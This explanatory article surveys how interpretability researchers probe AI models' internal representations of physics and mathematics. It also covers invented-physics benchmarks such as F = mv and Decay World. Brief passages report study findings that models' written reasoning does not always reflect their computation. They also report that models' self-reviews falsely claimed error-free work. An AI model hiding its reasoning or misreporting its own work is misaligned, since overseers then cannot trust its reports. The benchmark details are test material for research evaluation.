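# Internal Representations That Let AI Systems Reason About Unfamiliar Mathematics and Physics

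## What an internal representation is and what has to be shown

An internal representation is a pattern in the numbers a neural network computes, where the structure of the pattern corresponds to structure in whatever the network is processing. For instance, a network working on a problem about falling bodies might compute a number that rises and falls with each body's height. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, look for such patterns. Unfamiliar mathematics and physics are a hard case for them. A system given a problem in a new domain may build an internal model of that domain or map it onto one it already handles well. It may also rely on shortcuts, which are rules of thumb that happen to give right answers to the questions asked.

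AI models now produce many right answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how researchers at Apple described the reasoning of language models as an illusion that collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. It also reports that models of the same type then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, an OpenAI model of this type solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt. How these models arrived at their answers internally is a separate and much less settled question.

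### Tokens, layers and activations

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, where two kinds of processing alternate. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the word "bank", which starts out ambiguous. Nearby words such as "water", "mud" and "fish" shift its numbers towards the riverbank sense. The second, a multi-layer perceptron, works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

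Each layer reads from the list and adds its result to it rather than replacing it, so at any depth the list equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, in which later layers can read what earlier layers wrote. Information stays in the stream unless a layer deletes it.

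A network's activations are the numbers at one layer for one piece of input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token in its residual stream. One can treat those 3,584 numbers as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A direction in that space works as it does on a sheet of paper, in that every point lies some distance along it. Much of the field works from the hypothesis that networks encode properties as directions, so that a text about a cat yields a point far along a direction for furriness.

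Numbers give the clearest example. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) had the Qwen model name the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model's activations for different numbers lie on a curve, but their position along a single direction also tracks the size of the number. One attention component copies the first number's size to the place where the model is processing the second, and adds it there along a separate direction. The two sizes then act as coordinates in a plane, where a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. Twelve neurons in two successive layers do much of the comparing, first within limited ranges of numbers and then across the whole range.

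A model's representation of numbers need not space them evenly. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found that some models place large numbers closer together, as on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 and 2 lie farther apart than 101 and 102. Cacioli predicted the distances between activations from the numbers themselves and scored each prediction by R², the share of variation it accounts for (1 is perfect). At the best layers of Llama-3-8B, predictions based on differences between logarithms scored 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for ordinary differences. A representation therefore mirrors a domain by reproducing relations such as order and distance, possibly in distorted form.

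### Four claims of rising strength

A pattern like this can support four claims, each harder to establish than the last: that a researcher can read information about the domain from the activations; that the model uses that information; that the same representation works for new tasks; and that the model built the representation on the spot, for a domain absent from its training. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science in *Use and usability*. They point out that signals leaving the retina already contain information about what object a person is looking at, but the brain must process those signals further before a simple readout could extract it.

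Researchers read a known quantity out of a network with a linear probe, a simple linear formula fitted to predict that quantity from the activations. The formula has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the quantity itself, even if the network had not. Even a linear probe can mislead if it has too few examples to fit. Cacioli had only 26 number values and 4,096 activations from which to predict them, so the probe fitted perfectly at every layer and its score could not distinguish between layers. A probe can also succeed because the quantity is easy to compute from the input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) ask researchers to check that an equally simple formula cannot get the same quantity straight from the input. The number line would probably fail that check for two-digit numbers, because a linear formula can compute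 their size from the tokens alone by adding ten times the first digit to the second. A convincing readout needs fresh test cases and a comparison with the raw input or with a randomized network.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Li and colleagues describe how a probe could succeed because one part of a layer's activations contains a perfect model of the domain, even though the rest of the network reads only the other part. To rule this out, researchers use an intervention, in which they deliberately change activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Steering does this by adding a chosen vector. Hindupur and colleagues instead copied activations from a run on a prompt with the numbers 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10. The model then gave 3 as the maximum. The copied activations had carried over the information that the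 first number was larger, but not the number 60 itself.

A representation is deployable if it plays a causal part in the answer, and inert if a researcher can read it out but it plays no such part. Cacioli may have found an inert one. In early layers, pushing activations along the number-size direction had about four times the effect of pushing them in random directions. In later layers, where the logarithmic ordering was clearest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. The models also ordered durations and distances logarithmically but compared them no better than chance. This intervention tested only a straight-line change, so a different one might reveal a use for the late layers. As Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, a successful intervention shows that a direction is enough to change the answer but not that the model needs it, because other routes through the network may lead to the same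 result.

A model can use a representation in one task but not in another. Hindupur and colleagues restrict their claim to comparison, and note that addition may use curved structure that comparison does not. Li and colleagues call a world model "local" when a representation explains behaviour only in some contexts, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones. A broader model is attractive because it can be reused. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, explains that a system that has learned how its environment changes can pursue a new goal without relearning the environment. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) makes the same point with Kepler, whose laws predicted the motion of the planets, and Newton, whose laws also covered cannonballs and tides. To test for transfer, a researcher keeps the domain and changes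 the task. Good scores on the new task leave some doubt, because the model may solve it with a separate method. An intervention on one representation that shifts the answers in both tasks is better evidence.

The number line cannot show that a model builds representations of unfamiliar domains, because numbers are common in the training text of language models. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in 500,000 web documents. In an unfamiliar domain, a model has to rely on in-context learning, which means adapting to material in the prompt without changing its weights. To show that the model built a representation there, a researcher has to show that the domain was absent from training, that the pattern appears only after the model has read the new rules or examples, and that the pattern then passes the tests for use and transfer. Researchers disagree about how often patterns that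 form this way pass those tests. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that longer prompts can cause a sudden reorganization of the activations, but also an argument by Lepori and colleagues that the model may be unable to use the result in later predictions. According to the paper's title, a few worked examples can get the model to use it.

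### World models

A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and the rules that govern them. In chess, the states are arrangements of the pieces, and the rules determine which arrangements can follow a given one. Quanta Magazine has compared a world model to a snow globe inside the computer, which the system can use to test predictions before acting on them. Oh notes that some researchers use the term for a separate component that simulates what happens next, while others use it for any predictive structure spread through a network's activations. *Beyond World Models* (2025) requires that the representation track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change.

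Li and colleagues require only states, and they give the requirement a mathematical form. Let *w* be a state of the world, here a pair of numbers. Let *α* be the process that turns it into input, here writing the numbers into a prompt. Let *f₁* be the layers up to the point of inspection, and let *g* be a simple function of the activations, such as a linear probe. The network contains a world model if, to a good approximation,

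*g*(*f₁*(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*)

where *φ*(*w*) is some simple description of the state, such as the size of the first number. The model is causal if the value of *g* also determines some aspect of the output, such as which number the network calls larger.

The difference between representing states and representing rules matters a good deal in physics. A model whose activations track a planet's position and speed could use them in a correct law of gravity or in a patchwork of approximations. A probe for position and speed would score the same either way.

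### Four forms a representation could take

Suppose a prompt describes an invented force that pulls two bodies together more strongly the farther apart they are. A model could represent this force as a geometric map, with one direction in its activations for distance and another for force. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a map of this type for the positions of objects in space, and reports that intervening on the map changed the model's predictions.

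The model could instead work with symbols that have roles. One symbol stands for distance, another for force, and a rule applies to whatever fills each role. Baker and colleagues connect this format with language-of-thought theories, in which mental operations work only on items that follow a fixed syntax.

The model could instead treat the attraction as a stretched spring. An analogy carries relations, not just surface features, from a known domain to a new one, so the model would predict, without a new derivation, that the bodies swing back and forth. Finally, the model could form an image-like sketch that preserves the scene's layout, so that rotating the scene rotates the sketch. Philosophers call this format iconic, and one reason to look for it in machines is that physicists report thinking in pictures.

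These forms overlap. A map of positions is partly a sketch because it preserves spatial layout, and the spring in the analogy must itself take some form in the activations. But each form calls for a different experiment. A researcher could look for the map with a probe for distance. To test for symbols, they could swap what fills a role and check whether the model still applies the rule. To test for the analogy, they could disrupt the model's representation of springs and see whether its answers about the new force get worse. To test for the sketch, they could rotate the scene in the prompt and look for a matching change in the activations.

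### Why right answers do not settle the question

Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a long-running dispute about what language models learn. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained on text learns a compressed, usable representation of the world behind the text. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attributes the models' successes to "approximate retrieval" from vast amounts of memorized training data, and either account can explain a high test score.

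In the extreme case, no processing is necessary. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Beckmann and Queloz cite a larger version, the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 "Blockhead", a hypothetical machine that imitates intelligence by looking up every reply.

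Real networks can differ just as much internally while behaving identically. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by standard training. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture is the network's complete behaviour and no input could tell the two apart. The evolved network had close to one component for each feature of the image, while the trained network split single features into disconnected pieces and mixed them with others. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network was far better at producing meaningful variations on the skull. These are toy networks, and it is a hypothesis that the findings extend to language models.

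A network can contain an internal model and also rely on heuristics. One trained on the board game Othello contains a readable model of the board, and Li and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that the network also relies on a variety of brittle heuristics.

A model's written working is not a full record of what its layers computed. A chain of thought is the text a model produces on the way to an answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes these texts as a boon for safety researchers, but with the reservation that they don't always reveal what the model is thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models in separate prompts whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X.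 Some answered yes both times, with a plausible argument for each. The rate reached 13% in one widely used model but was only 0.37% in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. Reasoning models are clearly more consistent, but a consistent text can still leave out part of the computation.

On familiar problems, a shortcut may work as well as a model of the domain, and the difference shows when conditions change. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that gave near-perfect driving directions in New York City without an accurate internal map. The map implied by its routes included streets that could not exist, and its performance broke down when detours forced it off the usual routes. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to do the most harm at the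 edge of human knowledge, where training data are scarce and AI could contribute most. A physicist working there has no known answers to check the system's results against, and if the system relies on shortcuts, one correct result is poor evidence that the next will be correct.

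## Choosing a domain the model cannot have memorized

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded three leading models' work on ordinary physics problems. They found that the models had nearly saturated the main benchmarks and that some of the remaining errors were in the questions or the grading. These scores may reflect recall, since textbooks and worked solutions are in the training data. To tell recall from reasoning, a tester needs a domain where recall gives the wrong answer.

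### Renaming, altering and simulating

The easiest method is to rename the terms of a known domain. Mystery BlocksWorld, for example, gives unrelated names to the actions in a puzzle about stacking blocks. The tester already has the right answers, and any drop in score from the original version shows how much the model relied on familiar words. But the structure is unchanged, so a model that recognizes it can translate the problem back and recall the solution.

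If the laws of physics are changed, a model can't get the right answer by recalling it. For example, if force produces velocity instead of acceleration, the textbook answer is wrong, and a model that gives it is relying on what it memorized. Failures are harder to interpret, though, because a model may have understood the new law but reverted to the old one while calculating. The altered law may also stay close to the original. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to an earlier benchmark, NewtonBench, which alters known laws but keeps their general form.

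The most ambitious method is to simulate a new world governed by a law the tester writes. The model runs experiments in this world, and a program computes the results. Each run produces new data, and the tester can see whether the model chooses useful experiments. Such worlds take expert effort to design, and the model must also write code and handle noisy data. It can fail at any of these tasks, including choosing experiments, even if its hypothesis about the law is correct.

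A tester can also leave the domain alone and restrict the training, as with models trained only on old texts.

### A worked example

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) replaces Newton's law F = ma with F = mv, where F is the force on a body, m its mass, a its acceleration and v its speed. Suppose a steady force of 6 acts on a body of mass 2, in arbitrary units. Under F = mv, the body moves at F/m = 3 as soon as the force begins, keeps that speed, and stops when the force ends. Under Newton's law, the same force gives an acceleration of 3, so a body starting from rest has a speed of Ft/m after t seconds, which is 3 after one second and 30 after ten. When the force ends, the body keeps moving at the speed it has reached.

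The distances also differ. Doubling the time doubles the distance under F = mv, where the body covers Ft/m, but quadruples it under Newton's law, where the body covers Ft²/(2m).

| Question | F = mv | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after 10 seconds of the push | 3 | 30 |
| Distance after 20 seconds, compared with 10 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Time to fall from a tower twice as tall | 2 times | about 1.4 times |
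| Time for a block twice as heavy to cover the same track | 2 times | about 1.4 times |
| Motion after the push ends, without friction | none | continues at the speed reached |

An answer from the right-hand column shows that the model has slipped back to ordinary physics. Some questions cannot detect this because both laws give the same answer. For example, both give a speed of 3 after exactly one second, and under both the lighter of two blocks wins a race. The tester has to ask for numbers and choose times and distances at which the laws disagree.

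### Checking for contamination

Once researchers publish an invented world, it can enter the training data of later models. ARIA (2026), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, therefore withholds the details of five virtual worlds it uses to test models. It discloses only that each has around five rules and behaves in ways completely atypical of Earth. Wiemann and colleagues published eleven of their worlds and kept another eleven private. If a later model did much better on the public half than earlier models' results would predict, leakage would be the likely explanation. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, share their test diagrams only on request, also to keep them out of training data. Zhang released every prompt, response and verdict, which lets anyone audit the study but makes its worlds a poor test for models trained after the release.

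A world can be kept secret and still use familiar physics. One DiscoverPhysics world uses a force that fades exponentially with distance, which physicists know as the Yukawa force. Even F = mv resembles the motion of a body through syrup, whose speed depends almost entirely on the current push. Such worlds are new to a model only in the setting where the law applies and the consequences it has there.

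Testers can also look for imported physics in the responses. Zhang bans words such as "inertia" and "momentum" when the model states its rules, but a model can easily get around a word list by accident. One model wrote "heavier per equal volume", which means density, and only a human audit reliably caught such cases.

A control world with ordinary physics guards against the opposite error, where a model reports strange laws whether or not there are any. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, placed one such control among fourteen simulated rooms with altered laws. They rejected 36% of the reports on the ordinary room for inventing anomalies or explaining ordinary motion without enough support. In one rejected report, a model decided that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it, but the ball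 had already been moving before each push.

### Three parallel worlds

Zhang's study splits theory building into four stages. In the first, induction, the model reads ten to twelve observations in everyday language and proposes rules that explain them. In the F = mv world, for example, it reads that a pulled block "halts where it is" when the pull ends, but it never sees the law. In the second stage, formulation, the model rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them. In the third, it uses the rules to predict what happens in new situations, and in the fourth, it reviews its own work for errors. Each stage runs in a fresh session and receives only the final text of earlier stages, so no hidden reasoning carries over.

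Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts in each of three worlds. In the first, F = mv holds. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% a second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a cup of water, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit. Two language models judged each output, and a human settled their disagreements.

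To pass, an attempt had to succeed at induction, formulation and every prediction. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, it also had to meet a standard of organization: the rules could not be too numerous, repeat each other, lack support in the observations or form an unconnected list. Zhang did not apply that standard to Decay World, so the headline pass rates aren't quite comparable across worlds. The last column of this table shows pass rates without the standard for every world, based on Zhang's published stage-by-stage verdicts.

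| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | Total without the organization standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 | 9/15 |
| Aristotelian | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 | 0/15 |

The F = mv world is easier than the Aristotelian one when judged on content alone, although the two are equally hard by the headline figures. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five F = mv attempts, and three of them failed because it did not write a tidy set of rules.

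Decay World has the most informative errors. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong ratio. According to Zhang, the model usually went wrong by applying the decay to energy and calculating the measured quantity from that. In Decay World, a pendulum released at 10° should swing to 10 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 7.4° after thirty seconds. In ordinary physics, a pendulum's energy varies with the square of its swing, so a model that applies the 1% loss per second to energy gets 10 × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 8.6°. The swing shrinks under both laws, so a numerical prediction is needed to tell which one the model used.

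Getting the directions right is weaker evidence than it looks, because the observations describe little except things shrinking and slowing. The zero pass rate also understates the model's performance. A model that gets each number right 62% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right in only about one attempt in seven. That would be about two successes in fifteen attempts, before counting failures at earlier stages. Eight of the fifteen attempts failed at the earlier induction stage, four of them because the model did not tie all the domains to a single rate.

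Some of the other failures are weak evidence about the model's physics reasoning. Zhang reports that Gemini fell back on F = ma in four of its five F = mv attempts, but in three of those four its predictions passed every scenario, which is hard to explain if its rules were Newton's. One question in the Aristotelian world is about a feather in an airless chamber. The marking scheme requires the model to reject the scenario, since Aristotle held that a vacuum cannot exist. But none of the twelve observations mentions an airless space, so a model that reasons only from them has no basis for the required answer.

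The models were poor at finding their own errors. Among attempts with at least one content failure, the final review wrongly reported no errors in the earlier work in 5 of 6 cases for F = mv, 7 of 9 for Aristotle and 10 of 15 for Decay World. Five attempts per model in each world are enough to show that these errors happen, but too few to rank the models.

### Discovering laws by experiment

Zhang gives the model its observations, but in DiscoverPhysics the model has to collect its own. It sets the starting positions and speeds of test particles, and in some worlds their charges or masses, and chooses when to measure them. A simulator then moves the particles under a hidden law and returns noisy measurements. The model can propose a law and have a separate tool fit the law's constants to the data. After at most sixteen rounds, it submits a written explanation and a Python function that predicts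 motion.

Each submission gets two scores. The first compares predicted and true paths for particles the model has never seen. The second comes from another language model, which grades the explanation against a rubric written by experts. To pass, a submission needs a mean squared error below 10% of the variance in the particles' paths and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

Wiemann and colleagues gave eleven models five attempts at each of the 22 worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 21.7% and 36.4% on the same two measures, although its predicted paths were the most accurate. The best open models passed 9.1% of worlds within five attempts, and four of the eleven models passed none.

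The worlds that even the best models failed to solve contain something hidden. In one, thirty background particles belong to three kinds, one of which repels. Both leading models failed on all five attempts, each time submitting a law that gave every particle the same strength. Another world has ten invisible sources of gravity, which neither model ever proposed. In one run, Claude measured an acceleration nearly seven times what the visible particles could produce and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. In a third world, extra dimensions change how the force weakens with distance. In each case, the model has to add something to its picture of the world, because adjusting the constants of a familiar law isn't enough.

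The choice of experiments mattered too. One world has a force that alternates between attraction and repulsion. In one run, Claude measured over long periods, detected the oscillation and found the law. In another run that differed only in its random seed, it guessed that the force was constant, measured over shorter and shorter periods that were too short to reveal the oscillation, and submitted the wrong law after five rounds.

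Either score can mislead. GPT-5.5 identified the correct force in four of five runs in one simple world, but its predictions failed for a particle that passed straight through the centre because its code handled the enormous forces there badly. In a world built on a "fractional" version of the equation for gravity, the open model Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square force and predicted the test paths almost perfectly, but its explanation scored 0.5 because it missed the fractional operator. However, in two dimensions, one version of that operator produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.16. Qwen's estimate was also about 0.16, so it may have lost half the marks for describing the right law in simpler terms.

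### Results on newer models

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on two DiscoverPhysics worlds. On its own, the model averaged explanation scores of 0.52 in the oscillating world and 0.58 in a world with a ring of particles. With written lessons drawn from earlier experiments, its scores rose to 0.85 and 0.92. The lessons came from other runs of the same task, so they may have contained part of the answer. The gain shows that a model can use its earlier findings, but not that it can discover a law faster in a world that is new to it.

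Yang and colleagues set a harder task in October 2026. They placed twelve models in simulated rooms and told them only to explore and report what they learned, without hinting that the physics might be unusual. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, never did. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might differ and gave it a clue, it discovered the law in 28.6% of runs.

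To count as a discovery, a report had to state the complete law and back it with experiments. Claude Opus 5 named the right law in 16.7% of runs but never supplied adequate evidence. GPT-6 Astra supplied adequate evidence in nearly all its reports but usually stated only part of the law. In one room, it established that red balls attract each other but not how the attraction depends on distance. These rates aren't comparable to those from DiscoverPhysics, where the prompt tells the model to look for a law. The results suggest that models that solve ordinary physics problems easily still have difficulty noticing an anomaly and pursuing it.

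### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff looked for shortcuts in models' answers about pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people reason about machines. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the distance a person pulls the rope divided by the distance the weight rises. With an advantage of 2, the person needs half the force but pulls twice as much rope. Systems with more pulleys tend to have a greater advantage, but a pulley that only redirects the rope does not increase it.

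The researchers wrote 810 diagrams of pulley systems as drawing code, a format in which they thought models were unlikely to have seen such problems. They added redirecting pulleys to some systems so that the number of pulleys differed from the mechanical advantage. Claude 3 Opus and three versions of GPT-4 estimated the mechanical advantage, which ranged from 1 to 5. They were exactly right 23% to 26% of the time, little better than the 20% expected from guessing. Their estimates still rose with the true value, which accounted for 42% of the variation in GPT-4o's average estimates (R² = 0.42). On that figure alone, GPT-4o seems to have a rough grasp of the mechanics.

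Most of that relationship came from counting pulleys. When Robertson and Wolff included the number of pulleys and other features in the same statistical analysis, the pulley count was the strongest predictor for every model. The true advantage had a positive effect of its own only in GPT-4o, where it was less than a third as strong as the effect of the pulley count.

Two further experiments asked the models to pick the system with the greater mechanical advantage from a pair with equal numbers of pulleys. When one system was a random jumble of parts, they chose the working one 81% of the time. When the useless system was neatly connected but passed no force to the weight, the two models still available scored 51%, about the same as chance. The models could recognize an orderly system but could not trace the force along the rope. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better,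 but researchers can still use the method of finding a cue that usually predicts the right answer and building cases where it doesn't.

### What the answers leave open

Robertson and Wolff acknowledge that outputs alone cannot establish whether a model reasons with an internal model of the pulleys. Success in an invented world likewise cannot establish whether the model represents that world internally. In Zhang's prediction stage, the model can read the rules it wrote earlier. If one rule is that every quantity keeps 99% of its value each second, the model can get the right temperature by repeated multiplication, without representing anything about cups or heat. In DiscoverPhysics, the finished theory is Python code, and a tool outside the network fits its constants.

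Wrong answers are no easier to trace. A model that gives 8.6° for the pendulum may represent a single rate of decay and apply it to energy, or it may represent no general rate and have assembled a formula for this one case.

A model could score perfectly in the F = mv world either by building a new law of motion or by treating every body as though it were moving through syrup. Zhang's prompt forbids the word "friction", and the marking scheme fails any rule that explains the motion by a resisting medium, so a model that relied on the syrup comparison could pass only by leaving it out of its written rules. We would then have to look for the comparison in the activations.

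## Reading physical quantities out of a network's activations

Researchers usually start with a linear probe to find out whether a network represents speed, energy or gravity. The best-known early results concerned geography and dates. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used probes to look for geographical knowledge in language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that Meta's language model Llama-2 linearly represents the locations of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. A model can memorize a city's fixed location during training, but a network has to work out a ball's speed from the input because the speed differs from one video to the next.

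### Fitting and scoring a probe

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to make 392 short videos of a moving ball, with seven starting positions for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. Because they set the motion themselves, they knew the ball's direction and speed in every video. They then ran the videos through V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, without changing its weights, and recorded the activations at every layer. For the smallest version they tested, averaging the activations over all parts of the video gives 1,024 numbers per layer.

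At each layer, the probe predicts the speed *s* as

*s* ≈ *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*h*₁₀₂₄ + *b*

where *h*₁ to *h*₁₀₂₄ are the activations. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make the squared errors as small as possible. As in Cacioli's study, there are more activations than examples, so a close fit to the videos used for fitting proves nothing. Joseph and colleagues therefore split the videos into five parts, fitted the probe on four and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Doing the same at every layer shows where in the network the speed becomes readable.

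The split between training and test data has to keep related examples together. Neighbouring frames of a video look almost identical, so a probe fitted on one would do well on the other without having found anything general. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which probes several families of models for positions and velocities, puts each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set.

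The usual score is R². Suppose a probe predicts the position of a ball in five held-out videos:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Prediction | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Squared error if one always guesses the mean, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The squared errors add up to 0.10 for the probe and 10 for the constant guess, so R² = 1 − 0.10/10 = 0.99. A probe that does no better than the constant guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the predictions were 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the probe would get every difference between positions right but score 1 − 500/10 = −49. Some researchers report the correlation instead, which would be 1 here because it ignores shifts and changes of scale.

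Angles need an extra step, since 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. Researchers fit the probe to the sine and cosine of the angle, then calculate the angle from those.

### Probes that do the computing themselves

A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can read quantities that the activations hold in a more complicated form, but it is also more likely to compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this risk. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang call predicting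 the random labels a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Source of the activations | Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
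| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, but more than 21 points more accurate on the random labels. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. The control also changes the comparison between layers. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy, but a probe can identify individual words more easily there, so the difference may come from memorization.

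Accuracy on the control's random labels, however, depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomized model. Low selectivity therefore does not by itself show that the probe is at fault.

For a numerical quantity such as speed, researchers shuffle the true values among the examples and fit the probe again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* does this ten times and reports how much smaller the error is with the real values. In the example above, a probe fitted to shuffled positions can be expected to do no better than guessing the mean, which gives an average squared error of 2. The real probe's error is 0.02, which is 99% smaller.

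Fine-tuning makes the same risk much greater because it changes the network's own weights. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict the next state of a simulated fluid. The networks did badly on simulated supernovae, and a linear probe's estimates of the internal energy were off by about 140% on average. After the researchers fine-tuned a whole network to output the energy, the error fell to 18%. The network probably learned to represent energy during fine-tuning, but someone who saw only the 18% figure might conclude that it had done so all along.

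### Untrained networks and raw inputs

The untrained layers in the table, which apply random weights to ELMo's ordinary word embeddings, come within a percentage point of the trained ones. A random network computes many different mixtures of its input, and with enough of them a linear formula can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation with two hidden quantities. Once an untrained network had about 100 units, a linear probe could read both quantities from it almost perfectly.

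Linear probes on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, predicted the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes with an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. But the fitting procedure penalized large probe weights, which lowered the random network's score more because its activations vary less and so require larger probe weights. With a better-chosen penalty, the random network reached 0.66. Unless the baseline's probes are tuned as carefully as the trained network's, the comparison exaggerates what training added.

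Kutluozen and colleagues also predicted the activations from the positions. The positions accounted for 18% of the variation in DINOv3's activations and 2% in the random network's. The positions were easier to read from the largest of three DINOv3 models than from the smallest, but they accounted for less of the variation in the largest model's activations. A high R² for reading a quantity from activations is therefore a poor measure of how prominent that quantity is among all the things a network represents.

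In another test, they fitted probes on scenes in one drawing style and scored them on another. DINOv3's average correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and the random network's from 0.51 to 0.23. The directions for position partly carry over to the new style, so the probe probably didn't just pick up details of one set of drawings. R² fell as low as −58.8 because the activations had a different scale in the new style.

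A quantity may also be in the input already. Internò and colleagues estimated the total internal energy of a simulated turbulent gas. Estimates from a probe on a network's activations had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, compared with 0.32 for estimates from a linear formula applied to the raw input. This gap is weak evidence that the network contributed anything, because the input includes the pressure at every point, and the internal energy in this simulation is 1.5 times the pressure, added up over the whole region. The raw-input formula had a separate weight for every point, while the probe applied the same weights everywhere and summed the results. A raw-input formula built like the probe should recover the energy almost exactly.

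### Energy in language models

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, looked for energy in the activations of the language model Qwen3-14B. They simulated three masses in a row with springs between them, and wrote the positions at 32 to 512 time steps into a prompt. The model then predicted the third mass's position for 32 more steps, while the researchers supplied the true positions of the other two. Its predictions improved when the prompt included more time steps.

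Song and colleagues took the model's 5,120 activations just before it wrote each prediction and computed how strongly each one correlated with the energy, without fitting a probe. They reported the 30 strongest correlations at every layer. For kinetic energy, potential energy and the difference between them, the correlations were weak in the early layers and strongest around the middle. These correlations grew gradually with the length of the history and were higher in successful forecasts than in failed ones. For total energy, the correlations were clearly stronger than those for random numbers of similar size.

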